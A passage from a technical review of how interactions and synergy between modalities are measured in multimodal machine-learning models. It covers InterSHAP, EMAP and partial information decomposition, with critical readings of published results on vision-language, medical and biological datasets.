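The ordering makes sense, because only SNLI's labels describe the relation between the two inputs. But the score of 42.5, or a second difference of about 35 points of accuracy, is probably due in large part to the use of zeros as the baseline. The published scores imply that the early-fusion network got only about 47% with the first sentence zeroed, whereas a network trained on the second sentence alone got 66.3%. If the masked accuracies are replaced with those of separately trained networks, the second difference falls to about 16 points. This smaller figure reflects what separate models can learn from the data, while the 35 points reflect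 how one network's accuracy changes when its inputs are zeroed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline needs more thought.

Accuracy also brings back the problem of scale, since the two independent sensors look redundant when measured by accuracy even though the best model only adds their readings. EMAP avoids this error because applying it to an additive model returns the same model, so accuracy doesn't change.

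Wenderoth and colleagues ran SHAPE on their planted data, using F1 instead of accuracy. It gave 16.5 on the uniqueness data, where the correct value is about zero, and they attribute the error to the masking and the base values. On the redundancy data it gave −47.1, which is almost exactly what complete redundancy should give. If F1 is 97.4 with both modalities or either one, and 50 with neither, the second difference is −47.4. They count the −47.1 as a failure because the other measures disagree with it. InterSHAP found a positive interaction on the same data, so SHAPE described the redundancy better here.

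### Performance or behaviour

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish in general between a game whose value is the model's prediction and one whose value is its performance, measured as the negative of its average loss. The two games can have different interactions even when the model is additive and perfectly accurate. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ predicts its target exactly, and the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Under marginal masking, the prediction game has no interaction. But the average squared error is 3.6 with neither input, 1 with either one and 0 with both, so the second difference in performance is 0 + 1 + 1 − 3.6 = −1.6. This negative interaction indicates redundancy, which arises here because the inputs are correlated.

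Behaviour-based measures such as InterSHAP have the opposite weakness of counting interactions that don't improve performance, as they did on the random-label and redundancy data. When Wenderoth and colleagues used EMAP to remove the redundancy network's interactions, its F1 fell by only 1.8 points. They also compared two networks that predict deaths from intensive-care records. InterSHAP was 11.0% for one and 12.3% for the other, yet the interactions lowered the first network's F1 by 0.8 points and raised the second's by 0.9.

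Performance measures can miss interactions that matter for only a few samples. In the blood-cell data, 97 of 7,132 cells were B-lymphocyte progenitors. For this type, interactions added 0.45 to the average predicted probability, but removing them with EMAP had no effect on F1. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest that the class was too small to affect the overall score. Alternatively, the interaction might exist only in the probabilities, which can happen when a rare class starts with a probability near zero. Removing interactions from the logits would then change no decisions. Counting how many of these cells change class under EMAP would help distinguish the two explanations.

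Reporting both kinds of measure helps only if the performance measure isolates interactions. *MSCR* supplements InterSHAP with a table showing how often the multimodal model is right when both single-modality predictors are wrong. With three or more classes, a model can be right in such cases just by adding the evidence from each modality, without any interaction. Suppose the sound gives three equally common classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the video gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Neither predictor alone picks the second class. But if the modalities are independent once the class is known, the combined probabilities are proportional to 0.05, 0.16 and 0.05, which makes the second class the most likely.

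EMAP is also useful without labels, because only its last step needs them. For patients whose outcomes aren't known yet, comparing the model's predictions with those of its EMAP projection can show whose predicted diagnosis depends on an interaction, but not which of the two predictions is correct.

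## Synergy measured as information about the target

InterSHAP and EMAP both test whether a model's score is a sum of separate contributions from each modality. Another measure, from information theory, starts with a target, such as a diagnosis or the answer to a question, and splits the information two modalities give about it into parts. One part is also called synergy, but it is a different quantity from the interaction index, and a function that only adds its inputs can have a lot of this synergy.

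### Splitting up what two inputs reveal

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a target Y is its *entropy*, H(Y) = Σ p log₂(1/p), summed over the probabilities p of its possible values. The entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely values. The *mutual information* I(A; Y) is the average amount by which learning A reduces this uncertainty. It is zero only if A and Y are independent.

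The total information from two inputs doesn't show whether they repeat each other or work together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is any use alone. If both contain the same plain message, either one is enough. Williams and Beer proposed *partial information decomposition* (PID) in 2010 to separate such cases. It has four parts: redundancy R, which either input provides; unique information U_A and U_B, which only one of them provides; and synergy S, which only the two together provide. The parts must satisfy

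I(A; Y) = R + U_A

I(B; Y) = R + U_B

I(A, B; Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S.

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

S − R = I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y).

The right-hand side is a second difference whose value function is information about the target. An interaction index computed with this value function would therefore measure synergy minus redundancy, and would be zero when the two are equal.

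Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so PID needs a further definition. Several multimodal studies use the one in *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013), which is based on decisions. If A has unique information about Y, there must be some decision in which a person who sees A can expect a higher reward than a person who sees B. Whether such a decision exists depends on how A and B each relate to Y, but not on how they relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that the unique and redundant parts should depend only on A's relationship to Y and B's relationship to Y.

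To apply this, keep the joint distribution of A and Y and that of B and Y fixed, and let everything else vary. Among all the distributions Q that are still possible, find the one in which the pair reveals least about Y. Synergy is what the real pair reveals beyond that minimum:

S = I(A, B; Y) − min I_Q(A, B; Y).

The equations then give the other three parts, none of which can be negative. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes that Griffith and Koch arrived at an equivalent definition.

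Researchers proposed rival definitions because the first one gave a strange result. Suppose A and B are independent fair bits and the target is the pair (A, B). Williams and Beer's original measure assigns the inputs 1 bit of redundancy, although they share no information. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives each input 1 bit of unique information and no redundancy. Because the minimisation over Q in that definition can change the real relationship between the inputs, *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) proposes a measure that preserves it. Other researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus, and some of the properties researchers want from a measure are mutually incompatible.

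### Two bits, compared and added

When Y is the XOR of two fair bits A and B, the pair provides 1 bit of information about Y, which determines it fully. Neither A nor B is related to Y on its own, so a distribution Q in which A, B and Y are independent fair coin flips preserves the A–Y and B–Y relationships. Under Q, the pair provides no information about Y, so S = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now let the target be the sum, Y = A + B. It is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. A and B together determine Y, so they provide all 1.5 bits. Once A is known, Y has two equally likely values, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A alone therefore provides 0.5 bits, and so does B.

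We can find the minimum by changing the cases where the sum is 1. The two bits always differ in the real distribution when the sum is 1, but in Q they can always match, with both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the sum is 1, so its relationship with the sum is unchanged. B is now always a copy of A, so the pair provides only the 0.5 bits that A provides alone. No Q can go lower, because the pair always provides at least as much information as A. The synergy is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, the redundancy is 0.5 bits, and neither input has unique information.

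The interaction index for the same function is zero. Under marginal masking, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 with neither bit, 1.5 with only one and 2 with both, so the second difference is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0. The other three inputs also give zero because the function is additive. The sum has synergy in the PID sense because B provides half a bit of information about it alone but a whole bit once A is known. However, B has the same effect on the score whether or not A is known.

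The next table adds two more functions. The values for AND and XOR match those in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives the size of the interaction index under marginal masking, which is the same for all four inputs.

| Target | Total information | Redundancy | Unique, each | PID synergy | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
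| A XOR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| A AND B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 | ¼ |
| A + B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The additive function A + B has twice the PID synergy of AND, which isn't additive. Doubling A's weight removes all of that synergy, because 2A + B has a different value for each combination of bits and so determines both. PID doesn't depend on how the target's values are labeled, so it treats 2A + B the same as the pair (A, B). Changing the four values from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1, 2 and 10 therefore leaves every part of the PID unchanged, but it raises the second difference at (1, 1), relative to a baseline of (0, 0), from 0 to 10 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 7. So PID synergy can be high for a function with no interaction and zero for one with a large interaction.

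The two noisy sensors described at the start also have synergy in this sense. One reading gives about 0.16 bits of information about the condition, and both together give about 0.29. The sensors relate to the condition in the same way, so neither has unique information, and the PID consists of 0.16 bits of redundancy and 0.13 bits of synergy. Nearly half the information in the standard example of complementarity counts as synergistic. Liang and colleagues also found synergy for pairs of Gaussian clouds that a straight line separates as well as any classifier can. Synergy and redundancy both peaked when the two coordinates were equally informative.

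### Estimating it from images and text

With a few discrete values, a computer can find the minimum over Q exactly, because the problem is convex and has no false minima. Liang and colleagues' first estimator, CVX, sorts each modality into bins or clusters and solves that problem. It can handle about 100 values per modality. Their second, BATCH, works with continuous data and a limited set of labels:

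1. Train a separate classifier on each modality, to estimate the two relationships that Q has to preserve.
2. Take a batch of samples. For each label, a neural network assigns a weight to every pairing of one sample's first modality with another sample's second.
3. Rescale the rows and columns of these weights repeatedly until they agree with the two classifiers.
4. Train the network to make the pairs reveal as little as possible about the label, and subtract the result from the information in the real pairs.

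If the training in step 4 stops short of the true minimum, the estimated synergy will be too low.

Both estimators recovered the exact values for AND, OR and XOR. They did less well on high-dimensional data whose labels depended on one hidden variable from each modality. Liang and colleagues count all 0.56 bits in these data as synergy, but CVX estimated only 0.14 bits and BATCH 0.15. The gap may be partly due to the reference value, which assumes that a label that depends on both modalities is purely synergistic. The sum of two bits also depends on both, but it has 0.5 bits of redundancy. A model that fuses the modalities additively reached 66% accuracy on these data, compared with 74% for the best models and 56% for the worst, so much of the 0.56 bits may not require interactions.

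### Synergy in the data and in the predictions

The target can be the correct label, in which case PID describes the dataset, or the model's prediction, in which case PID describes how that particular model's answers depend on its inputs. The two results can differ because a model may fail to use synergy that the data contain, or may combine two modalities to predict random labels, as Wenderoth and colleagues' network probably did.

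Liang and colleagues used labelled data to estimate that synergy makes up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, and 83% in CLEVR, a similar set with artificial scenes. In hospital records, synergy was only 0.01 of 0.23 bits. They also analysed slides and genetic data from two cancers. For lower-grade glioma, only the unique information from the genetic data was clearly above zero, at 0.06 bits. That fits the low InterSHAP scores for glioma networks, although the two measures needn't agree. For pancreatic cancer, synergy was the largest part, at 0.15 bits, but there were only 209 patients.

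Replacing the labels with the predictions of trained models consistently made the parts larger. One likely reason is that labels contain noise that no input can explain, while a model's prediction depends only on its inputs.

### Twenty-six vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied BATCH to the predictions of 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE (whether a named object is in the picture), Reefknot (relations between objects) and PMC-VQA (medical questions).

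The two inputs were the average of a model's image embeddings and the average of its text embeddings. Xiu and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the answer options with both inputs, then with each one masked by random noise that had the same mean and spread as the real embeddings. If a model put too little probability on the listed options, they replaced its output with equal probabilities, so that a vague guess wouldn't look confident. They used the correct answers only to compute accuracy.

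Redundancy and image-unique information were small throughout, so nearly all the information was either synergy or unique to the text. MMBench and POPE had high shares of synergy. Reefknot and PMC-VQA had less, and more text-unique information. The next table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, where the last column refers to the accuracy a model loses when it doesn't get the image:

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and loss without the image |
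|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues describe the last two benchmarks as driven by knowledge, with text-unique information becoming more predictive of accuracy. It does, but synergy still correlates slightly more strongly with accuracy on both. The correlation of 0.36 on Reefknot is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Models from one family also share much of their design and training data, so 26 models provide less evidence than 26 independent cases would.

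InternVL and Qwen models consistently had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian models relied more on the text. Larger models in a family often had a higher share of synergy, but in Qwen2.5-VL the share fell between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions, even though accuracy rose.

To see when synergy develops, Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes and saved four checkpoints from each of its two training stages. Synergy and text-unique information both stayed low during the first stage, which trains only the connection between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. Both rose during the second stage, *visual instruction tuning*, which also trains the language model, on instructions and questions about pictures. Synergy rose more in the 7-billion-parameter model, and text-unique information rose more in the 13-billion one. Part of the rise may come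 from the model learning to choose one of the listed options at all. Before that, the rule for vague outputs would replace many of its predictions with equal probabilities, which carry no information.

Xiu and colleagues name three limits. The method needs a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't cover free-form text. Masking with noise only approximates a model that has one input. The results are correlations, so they don't establish how a model reaches its answers.

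### Does this synergy require interactions?

The PID equations show what synergy amounts to in these experiments. Rearranging them gives

S = I(image, text; Y) − I(text; Y) − U_image.

Since U_image was close to zero, synergy was roughly all the information the image added once the text was known. A model with high synergy therefore relies heavily on the image, so its greater loss of accuracy without the image is unsurprising.

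The small image-only parts, not the synergy itself, give some evidence of interaction. If a model's log-odds for "yes" were g(image) + h(text), replacing the text with noise would change h but not g. Pictures that favoured "yes" would still do so, and the image alone would carry information. In the sum of two bits, each input alone carried half a bit. Here the image alone carried almost nothing, which would be hard to get from an additive model that relied on the image.

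That interaction may be very basic, however. The noise replaced the entire text, presumably including the answer options, and without them a model can't use the image to choose between options A and B. Any model that reads the question will show this dependence, even if it does no more demanding reasoning across image and text. The rule for vague outputs alone could also have set the image-only information to zero.

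One could use EMAP to replace a model's logits with their additive projection, then estimate the PID again to see how much synergy remains. All of it would remain for the sum of two bits, and none for XOR.

### Keeping the question in place

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the vision-language analysis with 20 models and six benchmarks. The correlation between synergy and accuracy was at least 0.72 on MMBench, POPE and MMStar (whose questions are designed to require the image). It was between 0.35 and 0.40 on the other three benchmarks, which depend more on knowledge. On MMBench, the largest LLaVA-OneVision model had 1.47 bits of synergy, and its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 78.5% without the image. The largest Gemma 3 model had 0.15 bits, and its accuracy fell only from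 84.1% to 83.2%.

The amounts in bits can't all be right. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, but on POPE the four parts add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for one. The ranking of the models may still be sound.

Fang and colleagues' main experiment was on three models that take video, sound and text. They kept the question in place and decomposed only what video and sound added to it, I(Y; video, sound | text). The test questions were about music performances. These are the results for questions meant to require both video and sound, with information in bits:

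| Model | Unique to video | Unique to sound | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Fang and colleagues call the low synergy a "sensory synergy bottleneck". They also found large amounts of information unique to video, whereas image-unique information was below 0.03 bits for every model and benchmark in their vision-language analysis. Both the tasks and the masking differ between the two analyses. When the question is still present, a video can favour one answer by itself, so its contribution no longer has to count as synergy.

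Sound changed the models' answers without improving them much. It carried more than half a bit of unique information about each model's predictions, yet removing it lowered accuracy by at most four points. PID on predictions, like InterSHAP, measures a model's behaviour rather than its performance. Low synergy also doesn't show that the models merely add the contributions of video and sound, since a function can have a large interaction and no PID synergy.

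They also tried using PID in training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 MMBench samples, giving more weight to those where the model seemed able to gain more from combining image and text, and less to those it answered mostly from the text. Compared with equal weighting, this raised synergy on MMStar from 1.20 to 1.36 bits and accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3%. With Gemma 3 12B, synergy barely changed and accuracy on MMStar fell by almost two points.

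### Synergy inside the network

The inputs to a PID can be a model's internal states instead of the model's own inputs. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) studied two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models this way. At each of 32 layers, they averaged the states at the image positions and at the question positions separately, then decomposed the information the two averages gave about the model's score for the correct answer. The questions came from six groups in GQA, each with at least 900 samples that the models answered correctly.

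At the last layer, about 82% of the information was unique to the question positions. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the paper's results for LLaVA-1.5 range from 2.5% to 11%. Both results seem to contradict Xiu and colleagues, who found that synergy was a major part of the information in this kind of model.

The two studies measure different things. Attention can copy information from the image positions to the question positions at many layers before the last, and visual evidence copied there counts as unique to language. Wu and colleagues interpret their results this way, as a translation of visual evidence into language. The 82% is therefore compatible with a large contribution from the picture. Low synergy at the last layer is also compatible with a network that did more than add its inputs, since it could have combined them earlier and stored the result at the question positions.

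To test this account, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the image to the question in every layer of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that image-unique information, synergy and total information would all rise, and all three did on two of the six tasks. On questions about spatial relations, synergy rose by 26%, from 0.85 to 1.07 bits. The information unique to the question positions also rose, by 8%, although the blocked route was supposed to be its source. They attribute this to the network compensating in its later layers.

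Wu and colleagues' estimates also use a different definition of redundancy. They compress the states, transform them to be roughly Gaussian, and set redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information the two inputs individually give about the target. Under that definition, one of the two unique contributions must be zero, but the paper reports positive values for both on five of the six tasks, so the published figures must involve some further step. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values.

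*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "synergy" in another way. It measures how much a network's internal states reveal about the answer along directions outside the main directions of its image and text representations, then subtracts how much they reveal when each question is paired with the wrong picture. The result can be negative, unlike synergy as Bertschinger and colleagues define it. Across 22 models and 14 benchmarks, the result was higher for questions that required combining text and image, but its size isn't comparable with the synergy values, in bits, from the other studies.

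## What measurements on trained multimodal models have found

InterSHAP scores on real data have mostly been low. Across networks trained on tumours, blood cells, hospital records, jokes, hateful memes and videos, they range from 0.25% to 18%, and most are below 10%. The obvious interpretation is that these networks mainly add up separate evidence from each modality. A study of brain tumours gives the most detailed argument for this interpretation.

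### Slides and genes in glioma

In 2023, Steyaert and colleagues used microscope slides and gene activity to predict survival in patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They attributed the gain from combining the two to synergy but did not measure synergy. Swift and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline and measured the interactions between the two types of data.

They had 575 patients, 508 with lower-grade gliomas and 67 with glioblastoma, of whom 195 died during follow-up. One encoder turned each patient's slide into 2,048 numbers, and another did the same for the activity of 12,778 genes. Four fusion networks then received the same two lists:

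- **Concatenation** joins the lists and passes them through ordinary fully connected layers.
- **Gated fusion** mixes the two modalities with weights that depend on both.
- **Cross-attention** lets each modality select features from the other.
- **Bilinear fusion** multiplies 64 combinations of gene features by 64 combinations of slide features.

The performance measure is the *concordance index*, the chance that a network correctly ranks two random patients by survival. Guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over five random seeds, with InterSHAP measured on 115 held-out patients:

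| Fusion | Parameters | Concordance | Slide share | Gene share | Interaction (InterSHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 8.8 million | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Gated | 3.2 million | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| Cross-attention | 1.8 million | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Bilinear | 0.54 million | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |

The attention network showed the least interaction, although Swift and colleagues had expected it to show more because its design explicitly relates the modalities. They conclude that the better networks owe their gains to adding complementary signals, not to learning synergy.

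The low level of interaction is the better-supported half of this result. The figures for all four networks are within two percentage points of each other, and doubling them to allow for the uncertainty about the formula would still leave them at or below about 10%.

The claim about gains is weaker. All four networks used both modalities, so the rise from 0.636 to 0.819 does not measure the gain from adding one. Swift and colleagues write that every network beat the single-modality baselines, but the results table they cite contains no single-modality results. Without those results, readers can't tell how much the genes add to the slides or whether that gain is additive. Applying EMAP to the log-risks and checking whether the concordance falls would have tested additivity directly.

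### One weak network and three good ones

Swift and colleagues call the inverse relation between performance and interaction their central finding. The rank correlation is −0.80, but it comes from only four networks. Of the 24 possible orderings of four networks, 8 give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.33. Three of the networks differ by only 0.012 in concordance, about as much as one network varies between seeds, so the result is mainly a contrast between one weak network and three good ones.

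The weak network may have overfitted, since it has 8.8 million parameters and was trained on only about 460 patients. Across the four networks, concordance falls as size increases. Swift and colleagues raised the weak network's concordance to 0.71 with a more careful cross-validation, which suggests that at least some of the gap came from tuning.

The weakest network's interaction score is also in doubt. The main results give 4.82%, but a ten-fold cross-validation of the same network gave 1.05%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With a score of 1.05%, this network would have the least interaction instead of the most, and the rank correlation would become +0.4.

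The printed p-values also overstate the evidence for the differences. Cross-attention scored 1.79 points below concatenation, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 3.12 points. That interval implies a p-value of about 0.008, but the paper prints p < 0.001. For bilinear fusion, the interval implies a p-value of about 0.05, but the paper prints p < 0.01.

Swift and colleagues consider three explanations for the pattern. Attention might extract more from each modality separately, it might filter out accidental interactions that don't generalise, or slides and genes might carry biologically independent information. They favour the first, but bilinear fusion performed best and contains no attention.

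They reject filtering, arguing that bilinear fusion multiplies the modalities by design and so can't suppress interactions between them. I think this is wrong, or at least that multiplying the modalities doesn't force them to interact much.

 Suppose one of its products is (10 + u)(10 + v), where u and v are a patient's deviations from the average slide and gene features. This equals

100 + 10u + 10v + uv.

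For a patient with u = v = 1, the main effects are 10 each and the interaction is 1, which is 4.8% of the total. A product with large constants is nearly additive, and a network can learn such constants, so the bilinear network's 3.7% is also compatible with filtering.

Nobody has repeated the measurement on patients from another source. Swift and colleagues also grouped tumours by diagnosis under the microscope rather than by whether the IDH gene was mutated. They consider this a significant limitation because 10–20% of the lower-grade tumours may lack the mutation.

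### Why patients with high scores died sooner

InterSHAP also gives each patient a score. Median survival was 33.6 months for patients above the median score and 114.0 months for those below it. The higher-scoring patients died at 1.96 times the rate of the lower-scoring patients, or 1.42 times after adjustment for age, sex, tumour type and ability to carry out daily activities.

Swift and colleagues warn against reading this correlation as a discovery about the disease, because the score comes entirely from the predictions of a network they trained to predict survival. The product above shows how such a correlation can arise. A patient slightly below average risk, with u = v = −0.5, has main effects of −5 each and an interaction of 0.25, which gives an InterSHAP of 2.4%. A patient at high risk, with u = v = 4, has main effects of 40 each and an interaction of 16, which gives 16.7%. If most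 patients are slightly below average and a few are far above it, the high scores go mainly to patients with high predicted risk. The network predicts risk well, so these patients also tend to die sooner, and high scores are therefore correlated with shorter survival.

The score adds information only if it predicts survival among patients with the same predicted risk. Swift and colleagues adjusted for clinical variables but not for the network's risk score, so their analysis doesn't show whether it does.

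Some of the reported statistics are doubtful. The 95% interval for the ratio of 1.96 is 1.76 to 2.18, but with 195 deaths across the two groups, it should be at least as wide as about 1.5 to 2.6. The analysis may have included each patient several times, once per network or seed. The paper also reports no difference in InterSHAP between the tumour types (p = 0.86), yet 16.4% of the high-scoring patients had glioblastoma, compared with 7.3% of the others.

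Swift and colleagues suggest that high scores might mark patients whose slides and genes point to different outcomes. This would require the network to respond to the conflict itself, because an additive network given +1 from the slide and −1 from the genes returns 0 with no interaction, even though the two disagree.

### Blood cells

Wenderoth and colleagues do report single-modality results. One of their datasets contains protein and RNA measurements from 7,132 blood-forming cells, which the networks sort into four types:

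| Network | InterSHAP | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins only | – | 59.9 |
| RNA only | – | 64.3 |
| Early fusion | 1.9% | 71.3 |
| Intermediate fusion | 1.5% | 65.0 |
| Late fusion | 0.4% | 45.4 |

Early fusion beat RNA alone by seven points, and using EMAP to remove its cross-modal interactions left F1 unchanged. Complementarity should produce this pattern, but the early-fusion result had a standard deviation of 8.4 points across runs, which is larger than the gain. Late fusion did worse than either modality alone, as it did on some of the planted data, so its low InterSHAP may only reflect a badly trained network.

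The average of 1.9% combines very different results for different cell types. For B-lymphocyte progenitors, which make up 1.4% of the cells, interactions accounted for 0.45 of a total rise of 0.52 in the predicted probability. For monocyte progenitors, which make up 5.1%, they accounted for 0.12 of 0.94. For the two common types, they accounted for 0.01 or less. Wenderoth and colleagues conclude that the network depends largely on interactions for both rare types, but interactions accounted for only 13% of the rise for monocyte progenitors.

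The rarity of these cells doesn't explain why EMAP missed the effect. The F1 here is a *macro* average, which weights every cell type equally, so the 15 or so B-lymphocyte progenitors in the test set determine a quarter of it. If removing interactions had changed many of their classifications, F1 would have changed too.

The interaction may instead exist mainly in the probabilities rather than the logits, and a rough check does not rule this out. Converting the average probabilities to log-odds and adding the separate effects of protein and RNA gives a predicted probability of 15% for these cells, while the network gives 53%. The nonlinear conversion from log-odds to probability would not explain that gap by itself, but averaging probabilities over random replacements can also create an interaction. Measuring the interaction on saved logits would settle the question.

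### Intensive-care records

The other dataset, MIMIC-III, contains 36,212 intensive care records. One modality is a day of hourly measurements such as heart rate, and the other is five fixed facts such as age. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a standard network and a more elaborate one, MVAE, on two tasks. The tasks were recognising patients with a tumour diagnosis and predicting which of six periods a patient's death falls in.

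| Network | Diagnosis: InterSHAP | Diagnosis: F1 | Mortality: InterSHAP | Mortality: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First modality only | – | 80.7 | – | 17.8 |
| Second modality only | – | 52.9 | – | 16.5 |
| Standard network | 1.2% | 56.8 | 11.0% | 15.5 |
| MVAE | 6.8% | 58.0 | 12.3% | 15.7 |

Neither network beats the better single modality on either task. The 80.7 is so far from the other diagnosis results that it may be an error or a different metric, but on mortality both networks do worse than either modality alone. They barely beat the macro F1 of 14.4 that comes from always choosing the most common class, which covers 76% of patients.

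The paper's highest interaction shares on real data came from networks that had learned almost nothing useful about the task, so there was no improvement to attribute to the interactions.

### Training networks to use synergy

Three papers from late 2026, which share several authors, use InterSHAP as evidence that a training method encourages synergy. Each method works differently:

- *MSCR* rewards the combined prediction for beating the average of the single-modality predictions, and penalises heavy dependence on any one modality.
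- *InfMasking* hides random parts of each modality's features before fusion, and trains the network to reach the same representation, or the correct label, from what is left.
- *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* adds a separate branch for synergy, and trains it to agree with the fused representation while staying unlike the representations of the single modalities.

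The table shows each score without and with the method. The number of runs refers to InterSHAP, and the accuracies come from the papers' main comparisons and ablations:

| Method | Data | Runs | InterSHAP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and penalty | Acted emotions (CREMA-D) | 3 | 5.2% → 10.3% | 85.1% → 86.4% |
| Reward and penalty | Events in videos (AVE) | 3 | 4.7% → 9.2% | 87.4% → 89.3% |
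| Reward and penalty | Actions in videos (UCF101) | 3 | 12.1% → 18.2% | 52.9% → 54.4% |
| Hidden features | Humour (UR-FUNNY) | 8 | 5.3% → 9.3% | 63.3% → 64.3% |
| Hidden features | Hospital records (MIMIC) | 8 | 1.2% → 1.7% | 66.4% → 68.1% |
| Hidden features | Hateful memes (MUTE) | 8 | 0.3% → 8.9% | 64.1% → 70.0% |
| Hidden features | Misogynous memes (MAMI) | 8 | 3.8% → 6.7% | 63.4% → 69.3% |
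| Synergy branch | Humour (UR-FUNNY) | 15 | 5.8% → 7.3% | 63.8% → 65.4% |
| Synergy branch | Hospital records (MIMIC) | 15 | 1.3% → 2.5% | not reported |

InterSHAP rose in every row, and accuracy rose wherever the papers report it. The hateful memes are the most suggestive case. Without hidden features, the network's accuracy was 64.1%, no better than the 64.3% of a network given only the pictures, and its interaction share was close to zero. Accuracy and interaction share both rose when hidden features were used.

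Sampling noise limits the precision of these scores. The bottleneck paper's warning about small test sets also applies to the glioma study, which had 115 test patients. Swift and colleagues' version of the score should be less noisy because it takes absolute values for each patient before summing, but 115 patients may still be too few to rank four networks whose scores span less than two points.

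### Does a higher score mean better use of synergy?

Larger rises in InterSHAP do not consistently go with larger gains in accuracy. Hiding features raised InterSHAP by four points and accuracy by one point on the humour data, but raised InterSHAP by half a point and accuracy by 1.7 points on the hospital records. On the humour data, the synergy branch ended with a lower interaction share than hiding features did, but slightly higher accuracy.

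Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to synergy. Hiding random features, for example, is a standard way to reduce overfitting. In *InfMasking*, a simpler version that averages the loss over randomly hidden features reached 68.7% on the hateful memes and 67.4% on the misogynous ones, most of the gain in both cases. The paper doesn't report InterSHAP for this version, so it is unclear whether the extra interaction share contributed to the extra accuracy. In *MSCR*, the penalty on dependence alone raised accuracy on the video events by 1.4 points, and the synergy reward alone raised it by 0.9.

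A second kind of evidence, reported in *MSCR*, is the share of cases the combined network gets right when every single-modality predictor is wrong. On MOSI, a dataset of spoken opinions, this share rose from 4.9% to 34.4% for video and text. But the default fusion layer is additive, and on this task it outputs the sentiment score directly, without converting it to probabilities, so the modalities don't interact. Such a network can evidently still get about a third of these cases right, because the fusion layer has its own weights for each modality and its output can differ from those of the separate predictors.

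The paper also includes results for networks that use a Transformer, which can represent interactions, as the fusion layer. The new training method again gave a higher recovery rate, for example 25.7% instead of 11.8% on the acted emotions, but the paper reports no InterSHAP scores for these networks.

A test with a planted pattern gives better evidence. Both *InfMasking* and the bottleneck paper use Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in shape, texture and colour. The network receives two images and must classify whether the texture of the first is paired with the colour of the second in a fixed list. Neither image alone reveals the answer. An earlier method, CoMM, reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding features reached 77.0%, and the synergy branch reached 79.1%.

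These methods can therefore help a network learn a pattern that exists only in the combination of modalities. Applying EMAP to the networks trained with and without each method would show whether the methods did this for jokes or memes. If the accuracy gain disappears once EMAP removes the interactions, the interactions produced the gain. None of the three papers reports this test.

### Why the scores are so low

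**The tasks may be additive.** The low scores come mostly from tasks where each input predicts the outcome on its own, as tissue slides and genetic data do for survival, and faces and voices do for emotion. EMAP and PID have both found large effects of combining inputs when one determines what the other means, as a question does for a picture.

*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* compares a network trained on both modalities with an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks. The jointly trained network scored higher on humour (63.7% against 62.6%) but lower on two biological datasets that combine gene activity with chemical marks on DNA, with 82.1% against 83.0% for Alzheimer's disease and 89.0% against 89.4% for types of breast cancer. The paper takes this as a sign of synergy in humour and more independent modalities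 in biology.

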